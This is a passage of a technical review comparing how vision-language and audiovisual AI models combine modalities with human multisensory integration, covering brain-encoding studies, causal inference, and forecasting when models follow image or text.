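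Portillo López attributes the model's lack of variety to the absence of neural noise, but part of it comes from the experiment counting only the model's most probable answer. On the conflicting clips, AV-HuBERT gave "da" an average probability of 82% and "ga" 8%. The human variety comes from 44 people, and people differ greatly in how often they experience the illusion, whereas one model is more like one listener hearing 25 clips.

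A more demanding test would check whether AV-HuBERT and people identified the same clips as "ba". Clips vary widely in how well they produce the illusion, so there are differences between them to predict. This experiment has too few answers for that test, with 44 spread over 25 clips, or fewer than two per clip.

The experiment also lacks the conditions that would reveal causal inference, such as clips with the sound out of sync with the lips, or the reversed pair, a spoken "ga" with a mouth saying "ba", which people almost never fuse. AV-HuBERT's answers in either condition would show much more than how often it answers "ba".

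### Does the lack of an interaction rule out causal inference?

In people, one sense influences another less when the two disagree too much to have the same cause. Vision-language models don't seem to make this adjustment, since adding a term that let each source's influence depend on the other barely improved Barua and colleagues' additive rule.

But an observer that does causal inference can produce the same additive pattern. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a car in a photograph, and the accompanying passage $t$ describes that car with probability $p$ and some other car otherwise. In the notation used for the additive rule, the log-odds between the text's answer and the image's answer are

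$$s_J = e_V + \log\frac{p\,P(t \mid a_T) + (1-p)\,P(t)}{p\,P(t \mid a_V) + (1-p)\,P(t)} + \pi_0$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability of such a passage about an unrelated car. The image affects only the term $e_V$, and the passage affects only the fraction. The two still add, with no interaction, even though this observer allows for separate sources.

Doubt about the source limits how much the passage can contribute. Suppose the passage has a probability of 0.9 if it describes a red car, 0.01 if it describes a blue car, and 0.1 if it describes another car.

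| Probability that the passage describes the car in the photograph | Text evidence for "red" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |

This could help explain why the fitted text weights were often below 1. When a model sees only the passage, the question almost certainly refers to the car in it. When the model also sees a photograph, the passage might be about a different car. But this doesn't explain why the image weights were also below 1. Overconfidence in single sources remains at least as good an explanation.

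The additive fits are therefore compatible with both causal inference and forced fusion. The two can be told apart in people by how integration changes with the size of the disagreement, as *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) also points out.

Barua and colleagues varied the quality of the picture and passage but not how far apart their answers were, which is hard to control when the answers are words. Xie and Alanwar used a ruler, which has a natural scale, but their two sources never disagreed by more than a tenth of its length. They also told the models that both sources described the same marker, so combining the sources was the right response however far apart they were.

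A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models can at least use an explicit label. When the text described a triangle and the question was about a square, the leading answer rarely switched. The model only had to read the word "triangle" to keep the two shapes apart, whereas causal inference would require it to infer from the disagreement itself that the sources are separate.

Engineers can build causal inference into an artificial system through its design or its training data. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) applies the equations of Körding and colleagues to locating sounds with a camera and microphones. *Setting up for failure* (2025) trains networks on answers generated by a causal-inference model. These papers leave open whether a general-purpose model learns causal inference on its own.

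Some designs loosely borrow the idea of inferring whether signals share a cause. *Mind the Divergence* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions from words, voice and face, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of separate causes. When they disagree, the system weights them more equally. An observer that inferred separate causes would instead leave out the signals irrelevant to the question.

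### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the size of the disagreement in a vision-language model and measured whether the influence of one source drops sharply. The ruler task could test this with a few changes. The position given in the sentence would differ from the marker's position in the picture by anything from zero to more than half the ruler, and the prompt would leave open whether the picture and the sentence describe the same marker. The experimenter would present both, then ask for the position in one of them, as researchers do with lights and sounds in experiments on people.

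The table shows how much the sentence is predicted to pull the answer about the picture. The predictions assume errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 for the picture and 0.04 for the sentence, and even odds that the two share a source. Unrelated positions are assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.2, about the same as that of the markers in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. As in the earlier example with the dog and the cat, the observer uses only the gap between the two positions to judge whether they share a source.

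| Gap | Probability of a common source | Pull under forced fusion | Pull under causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

At the gaps Xie and Alanwar used, the pull grows with the gap under both rules, so a model doing causal inference would look like one with a slightly low weight on the text. The rules' predictions differ clearly only at gaps of about 0.20 or more.

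The average answer wouldn't be enough to show that a model combines the two positions, because these models often copy the sentence. A model that copied it on fewer trials as the gap grew could produce the same rise and fall without combining them. The probabilities the model gives to different numbers would help distinguish copying from blending. The order of the picture and sentence should also vary, because *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) finds that a model's apparent reliance on text can partly reflect the order of its inputs.

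A model might also ignore the sentence whenever the gap exceeds some fixed size, which is a much cruder rule than causal inference. Blurring the picture would show which rule the model uses. A blurred marker could easily seem 0.2 away from its true position, so a gap of that size is weaker evidence for two sources, and the sentence should still influence the model at larger gaps if the model uses causal inference. Under the cruder rule, that influence would stop at the same gap however blurred the picture was.

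## Do the layers of multimodal models match brain activity?

Brains and models can produce similar answers through very different processing, so many researchers compare their internal activity. They show the same film, picture or text to people and to a model, then check whether activity in one of the model's layers predicts activity in part of the brain. It often does, at least weakly. But multimodal models don't always predict brain activity better than single-modality models, and when they do, there are several possible reasons.

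### How an encoding model works

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that an encoding model predicts brain activity from a set of features, while a decoding model does the reverse. Here, the features are the activations of one layer of a multimodal model.

Suppose a person watches 1,000 film frames while a scanner or electrode records activity. The researcher runs the same frames through the model and puts the layer's activations in a table $X$, with one row per frame. The recordings go into a second table, $Y$, with matching rows. The next step is to find the weights $W$ that best turn activations into recordings. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) gives the usual formula, called ridge regression:

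$$\arg\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with thousands of units could fit 1,000 frames perfectly by chance.

A good fit is weak evidence of a match unless the same weights also predict activity for new frames. Researchers usually score these predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, as in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). They calculate this score for every layer and recording site, and compare it with scores from shuffled data. With films, the new frames should come from a separate stretch, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

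Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an alternative that needs no fitted weights. It measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ in the brain and in the model, then correlates the two sets of differences. If "dog" and "cat" produce similar brain activity, they should also produce similar activations in a model that matches the brain.

### Why a better prediction isn't proof of integration

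A site in the brain may receive visual and linguistic signals without combining them. Let $V$ be a visual feature and $L$ a linguistic feature, each independently +1 or −1. The table shows how much of a site's activity a linear map could explain.

| Activity at the site | From $V$ | From $L$ | From $V$ and $L$ side by side | From $V$, $L$ and their product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V + L$ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
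| $V \times L$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, a multimodal model could easily beat both single-modality models, but the electrode may only be picking up visual neurons and language neurons that lie next to each other. Researchers therefore also need to test concatenated features, which are the outputs of a vision model and a language model placed side by side.

This control can also miss real integration. Reliability-weighted averaging, the best-known rule in multisensory research, is a linear combination when its weights are fixed, as in $0.8\,x_V + 0.2\,x_A$, so concatenated features predict it perfectly. A site that computed it would fail the test unless the reliability of the cues varied during the experiment.

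Another control is an untrained network, because random weights still preserve some structure from the input. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), untrained networks predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, with an average correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained networks. The multimodal and single-modality models should also share an architecture and training data, since otherwise the multimodal one may predict brain activity better just because it is larger or better trained.

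### Electrodes during films

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) applied all of these controls. Seven people with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, watched feature films while electrodes inside their brains recorded from 1,090 sites. The researchers paired frames with dialogue in two ways, at the start of each word and at each scene cut. They defined an integration site as one where a multimodal model predicted activity better than vision models, language models or concatenated features.

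Training clearly mattered. At all 278 sites where they directly compared trained and untrained networks, the trained ones predicted better.

The best-controlled comparison used the SLIP models, which share an architecture and training images. SLIP-SimCLR learned only from images, by matching altered copies of the same picture. SLIP-Combo also learned to match pictures with captions.

| Comparison | Sites at word onsets | Sites at scene cuts | Sites at both |
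|---|---|---|---|
| A multimodal or concatenated model beats every single-modality model | 213 | 60 | 12 |
| SLIP-Combo's image encoder beats SLIP-SimCLR's | 218 | 73 | 28 |

The paper's headline figure of 141 sites, or 13%, is the average of the four counts in the first two columns. These weaker tests don't match the definition of an integration site, because a concatenated model can pass the first one. Of the 12 sites that passed it in both conditions, all were also better predicted by a multimodal model than by concatenated features. (The paper's table gives 28 for this last test, but only 12 sites were eligible.)

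Even an overlap of 12 sites may be coincidence, since two lists of 213 and 60 sites drawn at random from 1,090 would share about 12. The SLIP comparison found 28 shared sites, compared with about 15 expected by chance. But the models reliably predicted activity at only 498 sites, and random lists drawn from those would share about 26 sites in the first comparison and 32 in the SLIP comparison. Perhaps different sites combine the modalities at words and at scene cuts, but the overlap doesn't indicate a stable set of integration sites.

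The locations of the clusters are more encouraging, because earlier studies had linked many of them to combining sight with sound or language. The largest cluster was around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, including the superior and middle temporal cortex, and others were in the frontal lobe.

The SLIP comparison has a deeper problem, because both of its models are image encoders. SLIP-Combo was trained with captions, but its image encoder doesn't receive the film's dialogue. If it predicts a site better, training on captions has given it visual features that matter there. That doesn't show that the site combines the current picture with the current words.

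Models with this kind of training also tended to predict the candidate sites best, ahead of models such as BLIP that mix image and text through cross-attention. Subramaniam and colleagues checked whether their multimodal models were simply better at single-modality tasks, and found them worse at predicting the next word. They acknowledge that it is unclear what these sites do.

### Model units, brain networks and layer order

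*Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores, with a median of about 60% to 70% of variance explained. The study compared two models, CLIP and METER, with brain scans of 184 people watching film clips. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text and learned to match pictures with captions, while METER has layers that combine images and text. The researchers split the models' attention heads into thousands of small units, summarised each model's activity in 128 patterns over time, and fitted these patterns to the scans.

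By comparison, the average correlation of 0.14 in the electrode study corresponds to about 2% of the variance. The two studies used different kinds of recordings and different tests. Ren and colleagues describe fitting the patterns to each person's recording, but don't mention testing them on unseen clips. Ordinary regression with 128 random patterns would explain about 13% of the variance in 1,000 measurements of pure noise, and more if the signals changed slowly, as fMRI signals do. Their method reduces this problem by penalising extra patterns, but 60% to 70% still isn't a measure of predictive accuracy.

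They also report that CLIP's text encoder fitted the scans better than RoBERTa, a text-only model. CLIP's image encoder mapped largely onto visual areas and its text encoder onto language areas, while METER's two branches mapped onto areas similar to each other. This difference is probably due largely to the models' designs, since METER's branches exchange information and CLIP's encoders don't.

The patterns also fitted activity in auditory cortex, although the models received only frames and written descriptions. This is probably because what appears in a film is correlated with its soundtrack. A model can therefore predict activity in a brain area without receiving the input that drives it.

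If models and brains process information in the same order, early layers should best match early visual areas, and later layers should best match association areas. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) found roughly this in people playing a game. Layers of Qwen2.5-VL near the input best matched visual areas, and intermediate to deep layers best matched frontal and parietal areas. The paper doesn't present this pattern as a statistically established hierarchy. The match also depended on the prompt. In the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, the correlation rose from 0.020 without an instruction to 0.075 with one that asked for reasoning.

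In *From vision, sound, and language to shared representational geometry in multimodal LLMs*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on a 25-minute clip from a Chinese reality show. Thirty people watched the clip during fMRI and another thirty during MEG. The model's visual features mainly predicted activity in visual areas, its audio features matched the superior temporal cortex, and its text features matched temporal areas and the angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe. The model's visual, audio and text representations became more alike in deeper layers.

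This conference abstract gives no values for the increase. The result also concerns only the model, so it doesn't show that representations in the brain converge in the same way.

### Stroke patients and CLIP

Brain damage provides a stronger test than differences between models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, compared CLIP's image encoder with two networks of the same architecture. ResNet had learned to name categories, and MoCo had learned from images alone. The researchers used RSA on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects.

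In all four datasets of healthy people looking at pictures, CLIP accounted for part of the pattern of brain activity that the other two networks did not. In the three larger datasets, this effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where language is usually concentrated. It was about equally strong in hearing people and in deaf people who used sign language.

They then scanned 33 stroke patients with varying damage to the fibres between this visual region and language areas. The healthier a patient's fibres to the left angular gyrus, the more closely their visual activity matched CLIP (a correlation of 0.41) and the less closely it matched MoCo (−0.51). Connections to the right angular gyrus showed no such relationship. Better visual features alone would not obviously explain why CLIP's match to visual cortex varied with the health of a connection to a language area.

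The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Of the six connections tested, only this connection gave a significant result (p = 0.02), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. CLIP had also trained on far more data than the models it was compared with. When the researchers compared versions of CLIP and an image-only network trained on the same data, the effect disappeared in two of the four datasets from healthy participants and was no longer stronger in the left hemisphere. In the patients, it weakened to a correlation of 0.34.

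The patients also saw only pictures. The result is therefore evidence that language influences visual representations, but it doesn't show how the brain combines a picture with a sentence.

### Better models, no better match

In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) found that the most capable VLMs did not match the brain best, as would be expected if brain-like fusion made models more capable. They used RSA to compare six VLMs and four language-only models with fMRI recordings from 16 people who thought about 180 words, each shown in sentences or with pictures.

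With pictures, every VLM matched the brain better than its language-only counterpart. VisualBERT, a 2019 model, had the highest correlation in visual areas, at 0.48. In the language network, VisualBERT, LXMERT and the CLIP-style models had correlations above 0.3 and significantly outperformed the newer generative models, LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2.

With sentences, all the correlations were about 0.1 or lower. VisualBERT again did best in the language network, where LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 did no better than the language models inside them. In visual areas, the newer IDEFICS2 tied with VisualBERT.

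The researchers used each model's best-matching layer, which gave the generative models many chances to match because they have many layers. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that training to produce text may make the representations of individual words less expressive. For sentences, the causal mask may also contribute, since VisualBERT doesn't have one.

Part of the VLMs' advantage over language models came from having the picture as input. When the researchers removed it, the match with brain activity fell sharply for CLIP, VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT but barely changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. A VLM outperforming a language model that had no picture is therefore weak evidence that the VLM's concepts are more brain-like.

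The result for reading is even less favourable to VLMs. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three VLMs with the language models they came from, using only text as input. The study used each model's attention between words to predict fMRI activity and backward eye movements in a dataset of 52 people reading science articles.

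| Pair | Change in whole-cortex match with the VLM | Better prediction of backward eye movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | −0.0006 | yes |
| DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL | +0.0005 | yes |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | +0.0014 | no |

Across the whole cortex, the differences were too small to matter. The Qwen and DeepSeek VLMs gained an advantage as sentences became more visual, but visual content explained only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences, respectively. Science articles may contain few vivid scenes, so the effect could be larger with another kind of text.

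Even these small gains may not come from pictures. The VLMs had trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens, many of them text, and Wu, Ma and colleagues say that their comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra text. Idefics2, whose training changed its language model least, showed neither gain.

### Information decomposition in both systems

Partial information decomposition, which separates redundant, unique and synergistic information, might offer a common measure of integration. In *Representational interactions during audiovisual speech entrainment*, Park, Ince and colleagues (2018) applied it to MEG recordings from 44 people watching someone talk. They decomposed the information that changes in the voice's loudness and the area of the lips' opening gave about brain activity at 3 to 7 cycles per second, roughly the rate of syllables.

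In the most informative condition, people heard the matching voice in one ear and a competing voice in the other, so the lips helped them follow the right one. Compared with a condition without competition, redundancy increased in the left posterior superior temporal cortex and synergy increased in the left motor cortex. People with more redundancy or synergy understood more of the speech, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.34 respectively. These correlations may be too high because the researchers measured them at the peaks of their maps, and at least some of the maps already took comprehension into account.

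Redundancy alone doesn't show that an area receives both signals. Lip movements and the voice are correlated, so lip movements would predict activity even in an area that received only the voice signal. The change with attention is better evidence, but it doesn't show what calculation the area performs.

Studies of models apply the same equation to different quantities. In their analysis of LLaVA, Wu and colleagues used averaged internal vectors as the sources and the answer as the target. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the model's own distribution over answers as the target. A synergy of 0.2 bits about an answer is therefore a different quantity from a synergy of 0.2 bits about an MEG signal, even though the unit is the same.

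Other work comes closer to a common measure, but not for sight and sound together. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* measured synergy between signals in marmoset cortex and reproduced it in a simulated network, but only when the network had strong long-distance connections in both directions. The marmosets only heard sounds. Ferreyra (2025) used the decomposition to study how well artificial networks match brain responses to sound, and Pastore (2022) applied it to speech and the unseen movements of the speaker's mouth and tongue.

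A fair comparison would play the same videos of talking faces to people and to an audiovisual model such as AV-HuBERT. For both, it would treat the voice and lips as sources and internal activity as the target, and apply the same rule for redundancy. Even a close match would need careful interpretation. Rebbin (2025) warns that claims about what synergy and redundancy do in the brain often go beyond the arguments that link these statistics to mechanisms.

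### Shared information without a shared rule

A successful encoding model shows that a layer contains information related to brain activity, but it doesn't show that the multimodal model and the brain combine their inputs by the same rule.

Suppose a brain area computes $0.8\,x_V + 0.2\,x_A$, while a model's layer keeps $x_V$ and $x_A$ separate. A regression from the layer to the brain area will recover the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and predict the area's activity perfectly, even though the regression combined the two signals and the model did not.

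A layer with the wrong rule can do almost as well. If it computes a plain average of two equally variable readings, its correlation with the brain area is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\,(1 + \rho)}{0.68 + 0.32\,\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the readings. In ordinary scenes the senses mostly agree. With $\rho = 0.9$, the wrong rule scores 0.99. With unrelated readings it scores 0.86, so conflicts between the modalities make the error easier to detect.

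Small, targeted changes to the input can expose other differences. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examined networks already validated against brain data and found brain-like responses to such changes only in networks made robust to them.

To test for reliability weighting, researchers could fit the map using clear pictures and sounds, then blur the pictures without refitting it. Suppose the brain's weight on vision falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the layer only stores both readings, the score for unrelated readings drops from 1 to 0.47. If the layer changes its weights as the brain does, the map should still predict brain activity. The studies of films, pictures and reading couldn't distinguish these cases because they didn't vary the reliability of one modality relative to the other.

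## Can the comparison predict when a model will fail?

The additive rule can usefully predict which source a vision-language model will follow when the picture and the text each support an answer on their own. It helps much less when the answer depends on the relationship between the two. Even a perfect prediction of the model's answer can't show whether that answer is wrong unless someone knows which source is right.

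### A forecast from single-source tests

The method that Barua and colleagues used to test the rule can be turned into a forecasting procedure:

1. Choose a question and the two answers that the picture and the text support.
2. Give the model only the question, to measure the prior, $\pi_0$.
3. Give it the text alone and the picture alone, at every level of damage of interest, to measure the text evidence $e_T$ and the image evidence $e_V$.
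4. On other questions, give the model both sources with mild damage, and fit the two weights, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, by least squares.
5. For worse damage, put the new evidence into the rule and keep the old weights:

$$\hat{s}_J = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0$$

Damaging the picture or the text changes only the evidence from that source. Forecasting how the model will handle a badly blurred picture with text therefore requires its scores for the blurred picture alone, but not its scores for the two together. With six levels of damage to each source, 13 measurements per question (six for text, six for images and one for the prior) are enough to forecast all 36 combinations.

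Barua and colleagues didn't directly test whether weights fitted only on mild damage would hold for severe damage, because some of the damage they used for fitting was already severe. The weights did carry over to new kinds of damage, which is encouraging.

The earlier example of the additive rule used image evidence of −2, a prior of zero, and weights of 0.6 for text and 1.0 for the image. Suppose someone now gradually corrupts the text.

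| Text evidence | Predicted log-odds | Probability of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.20 |

The model's preferred answer switches from the text's to the picture's when the text evidence drops below 2/0.6, or about 3.3. A prior of +0.5 in favour of the text's answer would lower that threshold to 2.5.

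The procedure requires two candidate answers chosen in advance and the model's log-probabilities for them, but not access to its internal layers. The wording of the answers also matters. Gemma3-4B tends to begin a reply with a capitalized "No", so it gives almost no probability to a lowercase "no". When Barua and colleagues started its reply with "The answer is", the median combined probability of the two candidates rose from about 0.00000003 to 0.6.

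Many commercial models don't return these probabilities. An experimenter could estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this works badly when the evidence is strong, because the less likely answer rarely appears. It appears about once in 56 replies at log-odds of 4, and about once in 400 at log-odds of 6.

A model doesn't always give the answer that its log-odds favour. Barua and colleagues let the four models reason before choosing between the two answers, and asked each question twice with the option letters swapped. The models chose the same answer both times in 75% to 80% of cases. In those cases, the choice matched the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time. The match was 82% to 94% for the strongest third of preferences but 63% to 69% for the weakest third, where small changes can switch the answer. So even a perfect forecast of the log-odds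 would miss about a fifth of the models' answers after reasoning.

### Is the more confident source enough?

A much simpler forecast is that the model will follow whichever source, given alone, makes it more confident. In the example, this rule predicts a switch at a text evidence of 2 instead of 3.3, so the two forecasts disagree when the text evidence is between those values.

The additive rule with fitted weights predicted the strength of the models' preferences much better than this confidence rule. It's less clear that it predicts more answers correctly than a confidence rule with the same amount of tuning. If the prior is zero and the two sources disagree, the equally weighted sum of their evidence has the same sign as the stronger piece. Adding the evidence then picks the same answer as following the more confident source, and the two rules differ only in the confidence they assign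 to that answer.

Fitted weights change which answer comes out ahead, but a confidence rule could use them too. It would compare 0.6 times the text evidence with 1.0 times the image evidence and follow the larger. Barua and colleagues didn't test this tuned version, but with a zero prior it would again pick the same answer as the full rule. Perception research's idea of blending may therefore add little for someone who only wants to predict a model's answer. It matters more to someone who needs the probability, for example to decide which cases a person should check.

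The fitted weights help most when a model is strongly biased towards text or image. On scanned documents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B weights the two almost equally, and equal weights predicted 90% of the variation, compared with 92% for fitted weights. On photographs, GLM-4.6V-Flash favours the image, and equal weights predicted 45%, compared with 84% for fitted weights.

Forecasts are much worse without a separate measurement of the evidence in each picture. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted a formula that uses only the nominal level of damage and the strength of the model's expectation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the model followed the picture gets a higher score than one where it followed its expectation, so guessing gives 0.5.

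Looking inside the network worked better for most models. Three quarters of the way through the network, the difference between the two answers' scores gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 0.57, probably because the picture's evidence reaches the answer position so late in that model. This method requires access to the internal layers, and it is more of an early warning than a forecast because the model has already done most of its processing by that point.

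Attention seems to be a poor guide to whether a model will fail. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the structure of attention was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

### Local damage and confident errors

Reliability weighting correctly predicts that a model will neglect a picture when the evidence in it is weak. The evidence relevant to the question is what matters, and it may occupy a small part of the picture. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred only the surprising object, such as the eagle on the pirate's shoulder, the preference for the answer supported by the picture fell by 0.59 to 1.91 in log-odds, depending on the model. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the preference by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models they tested. Removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere changed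 it by at most 0.13.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When they cropped the picture to the object, these models kept the picture's answer 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. A picture that looks sharp overall can therefore still produce the kind of failure the rule predicts. But with yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, damaging the relevant object didn't matter more than damaging everything else, at least in the three LLaVA models they tested.

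A harder case is a source that gives strong evidence for a wrong answer. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this "modality sabotage" in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, and studied it in clips of people expressing emotions, from three datasets. For each clip, they used four language-model agents. One received a transcript, another a description of how the voice sounded, a third a description of the face and scene, and the fourth all three. Each agent listed possible emotions with a confidence for each, and a simple program added up the confidences.

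A modality counted as a potential saboteur if its agent put at least 70% of its total confidence on a wrong emotion. The sabotage was "successful" if the combined answer was that same emotion. Even then, the modality may not have caused the error, because other agents could have made the same mistake. Zhang, Kim and colleagues therefore focused on potential sabotage, and found that the voice was the main saboteur while the words helped most.

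With GPT-4o-mini, adding up the confidences instead of asking the fourth agent alone raised accuracy from 30% to 45% on the MELD dataset but lowered it from 35% to 23% on the MER dataset.

The additive rule can predict such an error, because one large number dominates the sum. But it can't show whether the source of that number is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose the voice gives evidence of +5 for "angry" over "sad", and the words and the face give −2 each. The total is +1, or a 73% probability of "angry". If past cases show that a voice that seems this clear indicates the right emotion only 90% of the time, its evidence should count as only log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The total then becomes −1.8, and the probability of "angry" drops to 14%.

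That correction depends on a record of right and wrong answers. Asking the model to rate its own input did not work as a substitute. Zhang, Kim and colleagues had each agent rate how clear and complete its input was, then weighted the agent's vote by that rating. With GPT-5-nano, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on MELD and 5 on a third dataset, IEMOCAP, and no dataset showed a worthwhile gain.

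This setup provides limited evidence about fusion inside a model, because every agent received its modality as a written description and the combination took place outside the language models, by addition. An error in the description of a voice could also be mistaken for an error in the voice itself.

### Facts spread across modalities

A model can also fail when no source is misleading but it has to use several at once. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this with small logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", and must choose which of four conclusions follows. The rules were always in text, but the facts could be in text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. Four open models that accept all three modalities each answered 1,000 puzzles per condition.

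The researchers arranged the facts in six patterns. Five of them have a right answer, and the table gives the average accuracy for those five.

| Pattern | What the modalities contain | All three | Text only | Diagram only | Speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the same decisive fact | 91% | 96% | 81% | 80% |
| Alternative | different facts, each sufficient | 99% | 97% | 86% | 84% |
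| Entailment | successive steps of a chain | 78–83% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Independence | one decisive fact and some distractors | 70% | 94% | 65% | 75% |
| Complementary | three facts, all necessary | 52% | 95% | 73% | 82% |

An ideal observer never does worse with an extra cue, because it can ignore the cue. But in the Equivalence pattern, adding a diagram and speech that repeated the fact lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with text alone. More information helped consistently only in the Alternative pattern, where each modality offered a separate way to reach the answer.

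The Complementary pattern is the clearest failure, and trouble reading diagrams or speech can't account for it. If each single-modality score is the chance of getting three facts of that kind right, and errors on different facts are independent, then accuracy with one fact of each kind should be about 83%, the geometric mean of the three scores. The models scored 52%. The drop varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-Omni scored at least 87% with any single modality but 50% with the facts spread across all three, while Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79% with the facts spread out, a point below its result with diagrams alone.

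Wang, Hou and colleagues similarly interpret the Entailment result as trouble with reasoning across modalities. That evidence is weaker because only the last fact in the chain directly supports the answer, and the single-modality tests contained just that fact. The earlier steps may simply have distracted the models.

In the sixth pattern, Contradictory, each modality led to a different answer. Baichuan-Omni followed the diagram 49% of the time, although diagrams were its weakest modality in the Independence and Complementary tests. A forecast based only on how well the model reads each modality would get this wrong. Fitted weights could account for such a preference, but only if they were fitted to tests with conflicting inputs.

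Two remedies helped, neither of them drawn from neuroscience. The first was to prompt the model to write down all the facts before reasoning about them, which substantially improved accuracy in the three models tested. The second was to make attention more even in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model. The same change in the middle or late layers did little.

The puzzles are artificial and the models have only 5.6 to 8 billion parameters, so current frontier models may do much better. But the additive rule wouldn't have predicted these failures, because it assumes that each source favours an answer by itself.

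### When adding evidence is the wrong standard

For some tasks, adding up the evidence from each channel is a bad strategy even for an ideal observer. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* describes a family of such tasks, which Marcus Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Some of the information in these tasks lies in the relation between the two channels, and in the most extreme version no observer can do better than chance by adding.

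Suppose a predator is looking and listening for prey in long grass. At each of six moments, each sense picks up something on the left, something on the right, or nothing.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | left | right | – | left | right | – |
| Hearing | left | – | right | left | – | right |

Sight and hearing each give two signals on the left and two on the right, so neither sense alone indicates a side, and adding them gives four against four. But both senses respond together only at moments 1 and 4, and both times they point left. If wind produces the isolated signals and prey produces the paired ones, the prey is on the left. An observer that multiplies the two signals at each moment counts only the paired ones, and so will find the prey.

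Similarly, a photograph of a flooded street and the caption "Perfect day for a picnic" suggest sarcasm only when combined. Testing a model on each source alone would yield almost no evidence from either, so a forecast based on those tests would be near 50%, even if the model recognized the sarcasm perfectly when given both.

Barua and colleagues found almost no interaction between image and text, but they built their questions so that each source supported an answer by itself, which left little for an interaction to contribute. The same may apply to some experiments on animals. The review describes work by Coen and colleagues (2023), who trained mice to locate sights and sounds. A simple additive model accounted well for the animals' choices and for activity in their frontal cortex, but each sense was informative by itself in that task.

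When a model has only a weak preference from each source alone but is confident when given both, the additive rule doesn't describe what it is doing. A departure from the rule on such questions isn't a sign of a mistake, so it's worth checking for them before trusting a forecast of failure.

### Fusion methods modelled on the brain

If brains cope with unreliable senses by changing how much weight each sense gets, engineers might make models more robust by letting them do the same. The usual method is a gate, a small learned component that sets the weight of each modality separately for each input. Many designers assume that a gate will learn to give a modality less weight when its data is poor.

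*Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on scans for prostate cancer. Each patient has three kinds of MRI image, and the two most informative about cancer are also the most easily spoiled, for example by movement. The researchers trained 180 models, some with gates and some without, on 1,500 scans, using two underlying networks, nnU-Net and Mamba.

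Gates lowered nnU-Net's average detection score by 0.037 and raised Mamba's by 0.005. In nnU-Net, the gate learned nearly the same weights for every patient, and replacing them with the overall average made no difference. In Mamba, the weights varied about 11 times as much, and replacing them with the average lowered the score by 0.036. The variation was therefore useful in Mamba, although that alone doesn't show that the weights followed image quality.

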